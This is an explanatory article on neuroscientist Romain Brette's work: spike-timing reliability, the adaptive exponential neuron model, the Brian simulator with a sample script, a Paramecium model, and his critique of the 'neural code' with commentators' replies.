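# Romain Brette: from models of spiking neurons to a critique of the neural code

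## Brette's career and the study of spikes

Romain Brette is a French theoretical neuroscientist and a research director at INSERM, the French national institute for medical research. Many neuroscientists know him for the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, a compact mathematical model of a single neuron, and for Brian, a free program for simulating networks of neurons. He later came to think that some of the ideas people explore with such tools describe brains badly, above all the ideas that neurons carry a "code" and that the brain "computes". His critique grew out of a fairly technical question about the timing of neurons' electrical pulses.

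A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells at contacts called synapses and sends signals along a thin fibre, the axon. Charged atoms (ions) have different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across its membrane, the membrane potential. Input from other neurons raises or lowers this voltage. If it rises far enough, channels in the membrane open and ions flow through, producing an action potential, or spike, in which the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon and triggers the release of chemicals at the far end, which change the membrane potential of the next neurons. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so one train of spikes differs from another mainly in when the spikes occur. The firing rate is the number of spikes per unit of time, averaged over a time window or over repeated trials.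 A neuron that fires 40 spikes in two seconds has a rate of 20 spikes per second.

### Training and posts

Brette studied mathematics, computer science and physics at the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon, a different school from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where he later taught. In 1999 he took a master's degree in neural network theory at King's College London. He recalls the subject in *Academic biography* as "not very different from current machine learning, but no GPU". He then took a second master's in Paris, in computer vision and learning theory, followed by a doctorate on spiking neuron models in Yves Burnod's team at Université Pierre et Marie Curie. The thesis is dated December 2003 in his publication list.

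He next spent a few months with Alain Destexhe in Gif-sur-Yvette, working on the dynamic clamp, a technique in which a computer injects current into a living neuron and continually adjusts it according to the neuron's voltage. There he learned electrophysiology alongside an experimenter, Zuzanna Piwkowska, and developed a way to correct the distortion caused by the recording electrode. In 2005 he did a short postdoc with Wulfram Gerstner at EPFL in Lausanne, where they developed the adaptive exponential model. Brette then became an assistant professor of computer science at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where he and Dan Goodman started Brian. Around 2008 he moved to the school's cognitive science department to work on hearing.

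Brette continued to study spikes themselves. With a doctoral student, Jonathan Platkiewicz, he investigated why the voltage at which a neuron fires varies in living animals. They proposed that the threshold adapts because sodium channels, which drive the spike, inactivate as the voltage rises. The neuron then responds best to inputs that arrive together, so it acts more as a coincidence detector than as a device that sums its inputs.

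In 2014 he moved to the Institut de la Vision, also in Paris, to lead a computational neuroscience team. The team studied the axon initial segment, a tiny stretch of axon beside the cell body where vertebrate spikes begin. Brette's theory makes the surprising prediction that moving the segment further from the cell body, which puts more electrical resistance between the two, makes the neuron easier to excite. Experiments with the physiologist Dominique Debanne confirmed this in 2021. A blog he started in 2013 led to a much-discussed 2019 article on the neural code and to a book, *The Brain, in Theory* (2026). Since 2023 he has worked at the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris.

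### Why spike timing is reliable

Brette's doctoral work took up a puzzle from laboratory experiments. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) recorded from neurons in slices of rat neocortex and found that spike times were imprecise under constant stimulation but repeated to within less than a millisecond when the stimulation fluctuated, as natural input from synapses does. Spike timing is called "reliable" when a neuron given the same input twice fires at the same moments both times. Mainen and Sejnowski took this as a sign that spike generation involves little noise.

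Low noise can hardly be the whole explanation, since the same neuron's spike timing is reliable under a fluctuating current but drifts under a constant one. In *Reliability of Spike Timing Is a General Property of Spiking Model Neurons*, Brette and Guigon (2003) asked whether this difference comes from the currents or from properties of the neurons. They used simulation and mathematical analysis to study a broad class of models, including the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which the membrane potential sums its input while leaking back towards rest, and resets after reaching a threshold.

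A neuron's spike timing can fail to repeat in two ways. First, noise can accumulate. This happens under a constant current because nothing in the input marks the time, so a neuron that noise has delayed by 3 milliseconds stays 3 milliseconds late, and the next disturbance adds to the delay. Second, the neuron can have several stable responses and settle into one depending on where it started. This can happen under a periodic current. For instance, a neuron that fires on every second cycle may lock on to either the odd cycles or the even ones. With aperiodic currents, which never repeat, Brette and Guigon found responses that stayed reproducible despite noise, different starting conditions and small changes to the input.

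A runnable version of one of their figures, Brian 2's *Example: Brette_Guigon_2003*, makes the mechanism fairly easy to see. It simulates 500 model neurons that obey

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = v\,I(t) + 1 + \text{noise}, \qquad I(t) = 0.5 + 3p\,B(t)$$

Here $v$ is the membrane potential, scaled so that the neuron fires at $v = 1$ and resets to 0, and $\tau$ is 33 milliseconds. The signal $B(t)$ fluctuates between −1 and 1 and is the same for all the neurons. The parameter $p$ ranges from 0 to 1 across the population and sets how strongly the signal affects each neuron. Each neuron starts at a random voltage and has its own noise.

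Without noise, the voltage of a neuron at threshold changes at a speed proportional to $I + 1$. If $p$ is below 0.5, $I$ never falls below −1 and the voltage always crosses the threshold. If $p$ is above 0.5, $I sometimes drops below −1. No neuron can then reach threshold, and for a given $I$ every voltage moves toward the same resting point, $-1/I$, so differences left over from the past shrink. When the input recovers, neurons with similar $p$ reach threshold nearly together. In the simulation, spike timing is reproducible across the population, and it is more precise when $p$ is above 0.5. The model is deliberately unphysiological. When $I$ is positive, voltage differences grow between spikes instead of leaking away, so the reliability does not depend on the leak.

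This is why Brette describes reliable timing as a kind of attractor. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or path that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push. A neuron with an attractor repeats its spike timing because the input erases the effects of disturbances, rather than because there are few disturbances. Tiesinga, Fellous and Sejnowski (2002) had come close to this idea from experimental data, showing that spike trains from cortical neurons in slices had more deterministic structure than random trains with matching statistics. Brette and Guigon's theoretical explanation applies to single neurons driven by aperiodic currents that cross the threshold and that the experimenter controls. In a living cortex, the same neuron often responds differently each time the same picture or sound is presented, and this variability has contributed to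 a long dispute.

### A spike is an event, a rate is an average

Brette (2015) argues in *Philosophy of the Spike* that the usual question of whether the brain uses a "rate code" or a "spike timing code" is badly posed, because spikes and rates are different sorts of thing. A spike is an event that happens at a time, while a rate is a quantity calculated from spikes by averaging over time, over a population of neurons or over repeated trials.

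Two neurons that each fire five times in 100 milliseconds have the same rate, 50 spikes per second, even if one fires at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 milliseconds and the other at 10, 50, 52, 54 and 90. If each drives a target neuron that needs three spikes to reach threshold, and the effect of each spike fades after about 5 milliseconds, the second train makes its target fire at about 54 milliseconds and the first never does. The rate can be calculated from the spike times, but not the reverse.

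For this reason Brette rejects the compromise that both matter and the truth lies in between. Someone who holds that timing matters need not deny that rates exist or that they vary with what an animal sees. The rate-based view makes the stronger claim, that one can throw away the timing and still predict what the network will do next. Formally, let $S$ turn the spikes a neuron receives into the spikes it emits, let $R$ turn spikes into rates, and let $f$ be a rate model, which turns input rates into an output rate. The rate model works if

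$$R \circ S = f \circ R$$

so that running the spikes forward and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging first and running the rate model. In the example above it fails, since $f$ receives 50 spikes per second in both cases and has to return a single answer.

Brette asks whether firing rates cause anything or merely accompany what does. Showing that rates vary with a stimulus does not settle this. Many neurons in the visual cortex fire more for a bar at one particular angle, but the oxygen level in the blood there also varies with the angle, and nobody concludes that the brain computes with oxygen.

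Defenders of rate coding reply that a cortical pyramidal cell has about 10,000 synapses, so the timing of individual spikes should average out, much as the motions of single molecules average out in the pressure of a gas. Cortical responses also vary from trial to trial in both the number and timing of spikes, which makes exact times look like noise around an underlying rate. In the 1990s, William Softky and Christof Koch objected that a neuron that averaged thousands of random inputs should fire regularly, whereas cortical neurons fire irregularly. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome answered that such a neuron would fire irregularly if its average input stayed below threshold, as can happen when inhibition balances excitation, because only chance fluctuations would then make it fire. In this "fluctuation-driven" regime, random input spikes produce nearly random output spikes without requiring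 precise coincidences.

Brette accepts that result for one neuron but disputes it for networks. A neuron's output spikes depend on its input spikes, so the two are slightly correlated, by an amount of order $1/N$ for $N$ inputs. Correlations this small can still affect firing in the fluctuation-driven regime, where firing depends on the variance of the summed input. That variance has two parts, one of order $N$ from the inputs separately and one of order $cN^2$ from their pairwise correlations $c$, and the two are comparable when $c$ is about $1/N$. With 10,000 inputs, this is a correlation of 0.0001, far too small to show up in most recordings.

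Variability between trials need not be noise. The state of the network differs from one trial to the next, and in visual cortex the activity of neighbouring neurons on the same trial predicts much of the variation in a given cell. In any case, most timing theories rely on when neurons fire relative to each other, which can stay precise even when their timing relative to the stimulus varies.

The argument is convincing against anyone who simply assumes that rates are enough. It is less convincing as evidence that rates fail in a particular circuit, because an estimate of order $1/N$ shows where errors could arise but not how large they are. Nicolas Brunel and others have derived rate equations that match simulated spiking networks, provided that connections are sparse and random and each neuron has plenty of independent noise. Brette replies that real cortex meets neither condition. That may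 well be right, but the rate view is then an approximation with known requirements, and the paper's claim that it has "virtually no empirical or theoretical support" seems too strong.

### *Paramecium*, the "swimming neuron"

A neuron in a dish or a recording chamber has no behaviour of its own, and Brette grew dissatisfied with explaining perception and action from neurons studied this way. On his home page, he writes of wanting to get away from "making computational stories about neural correlates". He wanted a whole organism simple enough to model. The usual candidate, the worm *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons, but they are about 3 micrometres across and hard to record from.

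*Paramecium* is a single cell about 120 micrometres long that swims in fresh water by beating some 4,000 hair-like cilia. When it meets an obstacle or a noxious chemical, an action potential triggers an "avoiding reaction", in which it backs up, turns and sets off in a new direction. This is why it is nicknamed the "swimming neuron". Brette first used it to practise on a newly built recording rig, then found that physiologists had published hundreds of papers on its electrical behaviour, many of them in the 1970s. He also has a philosophical reason for studying it. In *The intelligence of protozoa*, he objects that explanations in terms of symbols in the brain leave open who reads them. He argues that this problem does not arise with a one-celled creature, where one can study the organism, its body and its surroundings together.

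The preparatory work took about five years. For *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the "swimming neuron"* (2023), Elices, Kulkarni and colleagues held cells still, inserted two electrodes, and injected current while tracking tiny particles in the water to see which way the cilia were pushing. They fitted equations for the ion currents to data from 18 cells. In the resulting model, a rise in membrane potential opens calcium channels in the cilia. Calcium enters, and above roughly 2.4 micromolar the cilia reverse and the cell swims backwards. The calcium also closes the channels it entered through, potassium currents bring the voltage back down, and pumps clear the calcium away.

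The link to movement runs through calcium alone. With $C$ for its concentration in the cilia and $K$ for the reversal threshold, the forward speed amounts to

$$v = 500\,\frac{K^2 - C^2}{K^2 + C^2}\ \text{micrometres per second}$$

which is close to +500 at rest, zero at the threshold and close to −500 when calcium is high. Two more quantities describe turning: the tilt of the axis around which the cell spins, and the speed of the spin. Both peak near the threshold, the tilt rising from 13 to 90 degrees and the spin from one turn per second to four. The reason is that the cilia do not all switch back together. In nine cells the flow behind the rear end recovered on average 26 milliseconds later than the flow ahead of the front, and a lopsided beat of the right kind swings the cell round.

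The simulated cell swims in a spiral, as real ones do, and reacts more strongly to stronger stimulation. A 2-millisecond pulse of 0.3 nanoamperes bends its path, one of 0.5 makes it back up briefly, and one of 5 produces a full avoiding reaction. Elices and colleagues then let the simulated cell swim freely. When contact with a disk in the water excited the cells, the share of 100 simulated cells inside it fell from 19 to 7 per cent in 20 seconds. When entering the disk briefly inhibited them and leaving it briefly excited them, the share rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Cells following the same rule also moved up a gradient, and cells that responded this way to the carbon dioxide they gave off gathered into clumps.

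The electrical half of the model is better supported than the rest. The experiments did not measure calcium, which was inferred from the fit, but the inferred reversal threshold is near the roughly 1 micromolar found in earlier work on cells with permeable membranes. The form of the movement equations is an educated guess, with only some of their limits taken from tracked cells, and the senses are generic. The crowding and gradient-climbing therefore show that a spike, a body and an environment can together produce such behaviour without any further controller, but they do not establish how *Paramecium* does it.

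Brette's group is now studying the physiology of foraging in *Paramecium*. The group reports that the organism alternates between exploring and stopping on surfaces to feed on bacteria. When it senses bacteria, a calcium channel triggers the stop, and the swimming cilia halt while those around the mouth keep beating. The group believes that foraging involves memory and decision making.

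## The adaptive exponential neuron model and the Brian simulator

The *Paramecium* model belongs to a tradition that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley founded in 1952, in which the modeller writes an equation for the current through each kind of ion channel. A model of a cortical neuron can have tens of channel types and a hundred or more parameters. Fitting them to a particular cell is slow and often ambiguous, and simulating thousands of such cells takes a lot of computing. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has only a few parameters and takes little computing, but it leaves out too much. Under a constant current it fires at even intervals, whereas many cortical neurons gradually slow down, which physiologists call adaptation, and others fire in quick clusters, or bursts.

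The adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx, which Brette developed with Wulfram Gerstner at EPFL, lies between the two. *Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Model as an Effective Description of Neuronal Activity* (2005) combined two ideas from 2003. Nicolas Fourcaud-Trocmé and colleagues had replaced the sharp threshold of the integrate-and-fire model with an exponential term that imitates the start of a spike. Eugene Izhikevich had used a quadratic curve for the start of the spike and added a second variable that jumps at every spike, and had shown that the two equations could imitate the main firing patterns seen in slices of brain tissue. The AdEx keeps Izhikevich's second variable but replaces his quadratic with the exponential.

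### How the equations work

The model has one equation for the membrane potential $V$ and one for an adaptation current $w$:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L(V - E_L) + g_L\Delta_T \exp\left(\frac{V - V_T}{\Delta_T}\right) - w + I$$

$$\tau_w\frac{dw}{dt} = a(V - E_L) - w$$

The capacitance $C$ is the charge needed per unit change in voltage, so each term on the right of the first equation is a current. The first is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to its resting value $E_L$ with strength $g_L$. The exponential term represents the sodium channels, which open as the voltage rises and let in current that raises it further. $V_T$ sets the position of the exponential on the voltage axis, and the slope factor $\Delta_T$ sets how sharply it rises. As $\Delta_T$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary integrate-and-fire model with its threshold at $V_T$. $I$ is the input from synapses or an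 electrode, and $w$ opposes it.

In the second equation, $w$ moves towards $a(V - E_L)$ with a time constant $\tau_w$, so it builds up whenever the voltage stays above rest, even without spikes. When $V$ exceeds a cut-off, the simulation records a spike, resets $V$ to $V_r$ and adds a fixed amount $b$ to $w$.

Brette and Gerstner's values were $C$ = 281 picofarads, $g_L$ = 30 nanosiemens, $E_L$ = −70.6 millivolts, $V_T$ = −50.4 millivolts, $\Delta_T$ = 2 millivolts, $\tau_w$ = 144 milliseconds, $a$ = 4 nanosiemens and $b$ = 80.5 picoamperes, with the reset at $E_L$. At $V_T$ the exponential current is 30 × 2 = 60 picoamperes and the leak is 30 × 20.2 = 606, so without input the voltage falls back. Ten millivolts higher, the exponential current is about 8,900 picoamperes and the leak is 906. The difference raises the voltage by about 28 millivolts per millisecond, and the rise accelerates.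 $V_T$ is a threshold only in a loose sense, because with no input and no adaptation the two currents balance at about −45.3 millivolts. A brief pulse of current produces a spike only if it leaves the voltage above that point.

The effect of $b$ is clearest when $a$ is zero. The leak exceeds the exponential current most at $V_T$, where the difference is 606 − 60 = 546 picoamperes, so this is the largest steady current the neuron can absorb without firing. If an experimenter injects 600 picoamperes, the neuron fires, $w$ jumps by $b$ to 80.5 picoamperes, and the net input drops to about 520, which is too little for another spike. The adaptation current halves in about 100 milliseconds. After about 57 milliseconds it has fallen to 54 picoamperes, which brings the net input back to 546, and the neuron can start climbing towards its second spike. That spike adds another 80.5 picoamperes to what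 remains from the first, so the third takes longer to arrive.

Other parameter values give other kinds of neuron. The neuron fires in bursts if the voltage resets to 3 millivolts above $V_T$ instead of to rest. The voltage then restarts close to the point where a spike takes off, so the neuron fires again immediately, until enough $w$ has accumulated to stop it. With a resting potential of −60 millivolts, $a$ at 80 nanosiemens and $\tau_w$ at 720 milliseconds, the model fires after an inhibitory current ends, because the long inhibition has made $w$ negative and $-w$ pushes the voltage up.

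### How well it predicts spikes

Brette and Gerstner tested the AdEx against a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, rather than against a living cell. The detailed model had five differential equations and 31 parameters. As input they used two randomly fluctuating synaptic conductances, one excitatory and one inhibitory, which imitate the bombardment that a cortical neuron receives in a living brain. They used 15 versions of this input, each 20 seconds long, which made the detailed model fire between 4 and 35 times a second. They ran each version twice with different random numbers, once to fit the AdEx and once to test it.

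They found most of the parameters with procedures a physiologist could use on a real neuron. A small current pulse gave the capacitance, leak and resting potential, a very slow ramp of current gave $a$, and trains of strong pulses gave $b$ and $\tau_w$. To set the remaining two, $V_T$ and the slope factor, they looked for the $V_T$ that reproduced the target's average firing rate under each input. With a sharp threshold, the best $V_T$ changed from one input to another, but with a slope factor of 2 millivolts it hardly changed, so one value would work for all inputs.

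The fitted AdEx reproduced 96 per cent of the target's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. Brette and Gerstner also took parts out of the model to see what each contributed:

| Version of the model | Spikes missed | Extra spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdEx | 4% | 3% |
| Sharp threshold in place of the exponential | 12% | 12% |
| Constant current in place of spike-triggered adaptation | 15% | 16% |
| No spike-triggered adaptation | 17% | 38% |

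Removing spike-triggered adaptation lowered the model's score the most, though by less when the synaptic input was strong, as it is in an active cortex. The fluctuating input also helped raise the score. When the two models received a constant current step strong enough to make them fire, their first spikes coincided but later ones drifted apart because their firing rates differed slightly. Timing errors had built up in the same way under constant currents in Brette's doctoral work.

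Results on real neurons were more mixed. Rossant, Goodman and colleagues, with Brette as senior author, fitted several models to a recording of a cortical pyramidal cell from a 2009 modelling competition in *Fitting Neuron Models to Spike Trains* (2011). A simple integrate-and-fire model with adaptation scored 79 per cent on data held back from the fitting, with a 4-millisecond tolerance, and the AdEx did no better. The fitting had reduced the AdEx's slope factor almost to zero, which effectively removed the exponential term.

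Rossant and colleagues attribute this to where spikes begin. A cortical spike starts in the axon and spreads back to the cell body, so an electrode in the cell body records a very abrupt onset. The 2005 target had no separate axon, and its spikes began more gradually, so part of the exponential's advantage in that test probably came from the choice of target. Adaptation has held up better, since simple models that include it do well on real cortical cells. They did less well on a neuron from the auditory brainstem, which has strong currents of other kinds.

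Hertäg, Hass and colleagues (2012), in *An Approximation to the Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Neuron Model*, used a larger sample of about 100 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of rats and mice. They derived a simplified AdEx whose firing rate they could calculate without simulating every moment, which cut the fitting time from several hours per cell to between 3 and 13 minutes. They fitted it only to voltages and firing rates under constant currents, then tested how well it predicted individual spikes under fluctuating ones. Their score subtracts the matches expected by chance and compares the result with how well the real neuron repeated itself, so that 1 means as good as a repeat of the experiment. It averaged 0.74 when a match could be up to 20 milliseconds off and 0.64 at 10 milliseconds. These windows are much wider than the 2 milliseconds of the original test, but the model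 was fitted without any spike times from fluctuating input.

Researchers also use the AdEx to compare cells that have different channels, because it describes every cell with the same short list of parameters. A detailed model would need a different set of channels for each cell type. In *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025) studied neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine that change how readily neurons fire. They took 30 voltage traces from the figures of published papers, covering seven types of neuron and five neuromodulators, and fitted the AdEx to each. Because many parameter settings can fit a single trace, they kept the 16 best models for each condition. They found that some neuromodulators switch a neuron to another firing pattern, while others strengthen or weaken the pattern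 it already has.

### A threshold that moves

In the AdEx, $V_T$ is constant, so the adaptation current can delay a spike but does not change the voltage at which the exponential current begins to rise sharply. The model therefore lacks the adapting threshold that Platkiewicz and Brette proposed. Such a threshold rises with the voltage after a short delay, so a slow rise in voltage may never reach it, while a fast rise from several inputs arriving together reaches it before it can adapt. Brette later tested the idea experimentally with Bertrand Fontaine and the neurophysiologist Jose Peña, in work published in 2014.

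Models with adaptive thresholds have done well in tests. The winner of the 2009 competition, by Ryota Kobayashi and colleagues, is an integrate-and-fire model whose threshold jumps after every spike and then falls back through two components, one faster than the other. Rossant and colleagues found that it predicted about 86 per cent of the pyramidal cell's repeatable spikes in the data used for fitting, but only 66 per cent in held-back data, where the simpler adaptive model did better. They had had to split a short recording between fitting and testing, and they suspected overfitting. They also took an integrate-and-fire model with the kind of threshold Platkiewicz and Brette had proposed and fitted it to a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron that included the axon. The fitted model predicted 90 per cent of the spikes to within 4 milliseconds.

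### Brian

Adding a moving threshold to a model takes only one more equation, but in the simulators of the 2000s it could mean learning a special language or writing low-level code. Goodman and Brette (2008), in *Brian*, noted that many researchers still wrote their own programs in Matlab or C, although mature simulators such as NEURON and NEST existed. They reasoned that the time spent writing a simulation counts as much as the time spent running it. A model that takes three minutes to write and 10 seconds to run may well be preferable to one that takes half an hour to write and a second to run.

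Goodman and Brette started from teaching code that Brette had written in another language, Scilab, and rewrote it in Python. A Brian user types in the equations more or less as they would appear in a paper. In the syntax of the current version, Brian 2, a thousand AdEx neurons take a few lines:

```python
from brian2 import *

C, gL, EL = 281*pF, 30*nS, -70.6*mV
VT, DeltaT = -50.4*mV, 2*mV
tauw, a, b = 144*ms, 4*nS, 80.5*pA
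Vcut = VT + 5*DeltaT

eqs = '''
dV/dt = (-gL*(V - EL) + gL*DeltaT*exp((V - VT)/DeltaT) - w + I)/C : volt
dw/dt = (a*(V - EL) - w)/tauw : amp
I : amp
'''

neurons = NeuronGroup(1000, eqs, threshold='V > Vcut',
                      reset='V = EL; w += b', method='euler')
neurons.V = EL
neurons.I = 'i*pA'
spikes = SpikeMonitor(neurons)
run(1*second)
```

Each neuron gets a different constant current, from 0 to 999 picoamperes, because `i` is the neuron's number. The words `volt` and `amp` declare units, and Brian rejects equations whose units do not match, which catches a common mistake. The cut-off of about −40 millivolts follows the script in the Brian 2 documentation. The 2005 paper used 20 millivolts, but once the exponential term dominates, changing the cut-off shifts a spike by only a fraction of a millisecond.

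Python is an interpreted language: the computer works out what each instruction means as it runs, at a small fixed cost every time. A program that updated 4,000 neurons one after another would pay that cost 4,000 times in each step of simulated time. The first version of Brian avoided this with array operations. It stored the network as a table with a row for each variable and a column for each neuron, and a single Python instruction passed a whole row to fast precompiled code. Every step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, consisted of four such stages:

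1. advance the equations
2. find the neurons above threshold
3. deliver their spikes to the neurons they connect to
4. reset the neurons that fired

The time spent on arithmetic still grows with the number of neurons, but the time spent interpreting Python stays the same, so it makes up a smaller share of the total in larger networks. In 2008, simulating one second of a network of 4,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons took 3 to 4 seconds on an ordinary PC. Rossant and colleagues reported that with more than a few thousand neurons, Brian ran only marginally slower than custom C code. With only a handful of neurons, interpreting Python still took most of the time.

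### Code generation in Brian 2

Brian's lead developer is Marcel Stimberg, who joined Brette as a postdoc in 2011 and is now a research engineer at the same institute. *Brian 2* (Stimberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2013) announced a complete rewrite of the simulator, and *Brian 2, an intuitive and efficient neural simulator* (Stimberg, Brette and Goodman, 2019) described the result. Brian 2 translates the user's equations into a program in a faster language, usually C++, then compiles and runs it in the background. For the AdEx script, it would produce one block of code to advance $V$ and $w$, one to test for spikes and one to apply the reset. If the neurons had synapses, another block would deliver the spikes.

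The user can run these blocks in two modes. In "runtime" mode, Python calls them at each step, so the user can intervene with other Python code during the simulation. In "standalone" mode, Brian 2 also generates the loop that calls them, so the simulation does not return to Python at each step. This is faster, especially for small networks, but less flexible.

Generated code can take advantage of details of a particular model. Stimberg, Brette and Goodman compared simulators on a standard network of integrate-and-fire neurons. When all the neurons had the same time constants, Brian 2 was much faster than Brian 1, NEURON and NEST, because it could generate code specialised for that case. When the time constants varied by up to 10 per cent from neuron to neuron, Brian 2 could no longer do this and slowed down, while NEURON and NEST took as long as before. Brian 2 was still the fastest for large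 networks, but the comparison favoured it, because NEURON is designed for neurons with detailed branching shapes and NEST can spread a huge network over many machines, whereas Brian 2 runs a network on one. In another example, a graphics processor cut the time needed to simulate a model with many parameter settings by a factor of about 45. *Brian2GeNN* (Stimberg, Goodman and Nowotny, 2020) later introduced an add-on that lets a user move a model to such a processor by adding two lines to the script.

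The 2019 paper covers the experiments, bodies and environments around model neurons as much as simulation speed. One of its examples measures the firing threshold of 100 model neurons with different densities of sodium channels. The script sets each neuron to a guessed voltage, simulates 20 milliseconds, lowers the guess if the neuron fired and raises it if it did not, then halves the step and repeats. A file that only lists a model's equations cannot express this procedure, because each trial depends on the result of the last. Another example simulates an eye that follows a moving object. Sensory neurons respond to the object's position relative to the eye and drive two motor neurons, whose spikes make muscles twitch. The twitches turn the eye, which changes the input to the sensory neurons. The script includes equations for the muscles and the object alongside those for the neurons, and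 the simulation works whether or not one regards the spikes as a code.

In 2023 Brian won a French Ministry of Research prize for open-source research software. The encyclopedia article *Brian (software)* gives the prize category as documentation and lists version 2.10.1, released on December 5, 2025. Researchers outside Brette's circle also use Brian. *Bridging model and experiment in systems neuroscience with Cleo* presents a tool for simulating whole experiments, and ranks Brian 2 and NEST as the two most widely used simulators optimised for neurons without spatial structure. Cleo's developers chose Brian partly because they could add their own equations for light spreading through tissue.

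## The argument against the neural code, and the replies

From 2013 Brette set aside one day a week to think about the basic concepts of computational neuroscience, and posted the results on his blog. Words such as "code" and "information" had begun to bother him. He recalls feeling that the standard paper in his field was "more a rhetorical exercise" than modelling, because it recast data in vague terms. The posts led to *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes articles together with responses from other researchers, put it online in 2018 and included it in its 2019 volume with 27 commentaries. Brette answered them in *Neural coding: the bureaucratic model of the brain* (2019).

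The neural code is the idea that spikes carry messages about the world, which other parts of the brain read. Brette regards this as a metaphor borrowed from communication, and he distinguishes correspondence, representation and causality as three senses of "code". In Morse code, three dots correspond to the letter S, represent it because the operator at the far end takes them to mean S, and cause the operator to write down an S. For a neuron, correspondence means that its activity varies with something in the world, representation means that the activity stands for that thing, and causality means that the rest of the brain responds to the activity by reading it.

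Brette accepts the correspondence but objects that neuroscientists demonstrate it in an experiment and then write as though they had demonstrated the other two, for instance by saying that the brain "decodes" the activity. Cells in the heart fire faster when a person runs faster, so an observer could estimate running speed from their firing rate, but nobody says that the heart encodes running speed. In their commentary, Schultz and Gava dismissed this example as not a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette replied that they had not explained what makes an analysis reasonable.

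For decades physiologists believed that neurons in a part of the brainstem called the lateral superior olive encode the difference in loudness between the ears, because the cells they recorded fired at rates that followed it. In 2018 Tom Franken, Philip Joris and Philip Smith reported that earlier experimenters had been recording local cells by mistake, and had missed the principal cells that send signals on to other areas. The error was partly technical, since the principal cells respond only briefly to sounds from the side and are easy to miss, but Brette thinks the idea that neurons encode the difference also made the error hard to notice.

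### What a tuning curve shows

Much of the evidence for neural codes consists of tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one stimulus property while the others are held fixed. A tuning curve shows that the neuron is sensitive to the property. The claim that the neuron encodes the property is stronger, because it means the property could be recovered from the response alone.

Brette's example is the cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina. The electrical current in a cone depends on the intensity of the light multiplied by the cone's sensitivity to the light's wavelength. Light of intensity 2 at a wavelength where the sensitivity is 0.5 therefore produces the same current as light of intensity 1 where the sensitivity is 1. An experimenter who keeps the intensity at 1 can use the current to tell the two wavelengths apart. Once the intensity varies, as it does outdoors, the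 current no longer specifies the wavelength.

A comparison between two types of cone can do better. Suppose that cone B has the opposite sensitivities to cone A:

| Light | Cone A | Cone B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength 1, intensity 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wavelength 1, intensity 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wavelength 2, intensity 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wavelength 2, intensity 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

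The intensity cancels out of the ratio, which depends only on the wavelength. (This works for light of a single wavelength. Mixtures bring back some of the ambiguity.)

The same problem arises in sound localization, on which Brette had worked for years. A sound from the right reaches the right ear a fraction of a millisecond before the left, and some neurons in the auditory system fire more for certain delays than for others. An experimenter can measure this relationship, called a tuning curve, by playing one sound through earphones, varying only the delay, and counting spikes. Researchers then often calculate how accurately an "ideal observer", a statistical procedure that makes the best possible guess, could judge the delay from the spikes. The procedure uses the tuning curve, which holds only for this sound, at this loudness, from a single source.

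The ideal observer estimates the delay already knowing everything else about the sound, but an animal in a wood lacks that knowledge. If a neuron fires more, the source may have moved, or the sound may have become louder or changed in pitch. The ideal observer's accuracy can therefore greatly overstate how well the animal could estimate the delay from the same spikes.

Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Brette had tested this in 2013 by simulating neural responses to many different sounds. One popular theory held that the brain finds a sound's direction by comparing the total activity on its two sides. They found that these totals did not contain enough information to locate varied sounds reliably, but a decoder that took account of each cell's tuning could do so. This supports Brette's warning about experiments with a single sound. It also shows that a population of neurons can carry a property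 that no single neuron specifies.

In their commentary, Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno agreed that codes defined by reference to external things are a problem, and proposed replacing the responses of single neurons with the joint response of a population. This answers the argument about tuning curves, and the two types of cone are already a population of two. Brette objected that a population's response raises the same question of meaning as a single neuron's.

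### Who reads the code?

In an early post filed under *Neural coding*, Brette imagines someone a few centuries ago receiving a papyrus covered in hieroglyphs. That person can learn almost nothing from it until the Rosetta Stone is found, with the same text in Egyptian and Greek. A message informs a reader who knows what the signs correspond to and can make sense of the result.

A neuroscientist can see both the stimulus and the spikes, like someone with the Rosetta Stone, but the brain has only the spikes. Brette points out in *What is computational neuroscience?* that if a different stimulus had caused the same activity, the organism could never tell from the activity alone. Adding an inner reader does not help, because that reader would already have to know what the spikes stand for, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Robert Mirski and Mark Bickhard made the same point in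 their commentary, calling the mistake "encodingism" and arguing that it leads to an endless series of inner interpreters.

Adaptation, which many sensory neurons also show, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes per second when a bright light comes on and slows to 20 soon after, while a dim light produces 20 from the start. An experimenter who knows how the code has shifted can still tell the lights apart, and some researchers have argued that adaptation increases the information a neuron transmits. Brette replies that it does so only for someone who knows how the code has changed. Anyone who thinks the brain decodes these spikes has to explain how it tracks changes in the code when it has no other access to the light.

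Brette proposes instead that an animal builds up information from the relations between its sensory signals and its actions, much as a scientist builds up knowledge. It can learn how the sounds at its two ears change when it turns its head, without being told what either signal stands for. Schultz and Gava objected that information cannot be built, relying on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory. In that theory, information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and processing a signal can never add to the information it carries about its source. Brette answered that by "information" he meant what the organism knows.

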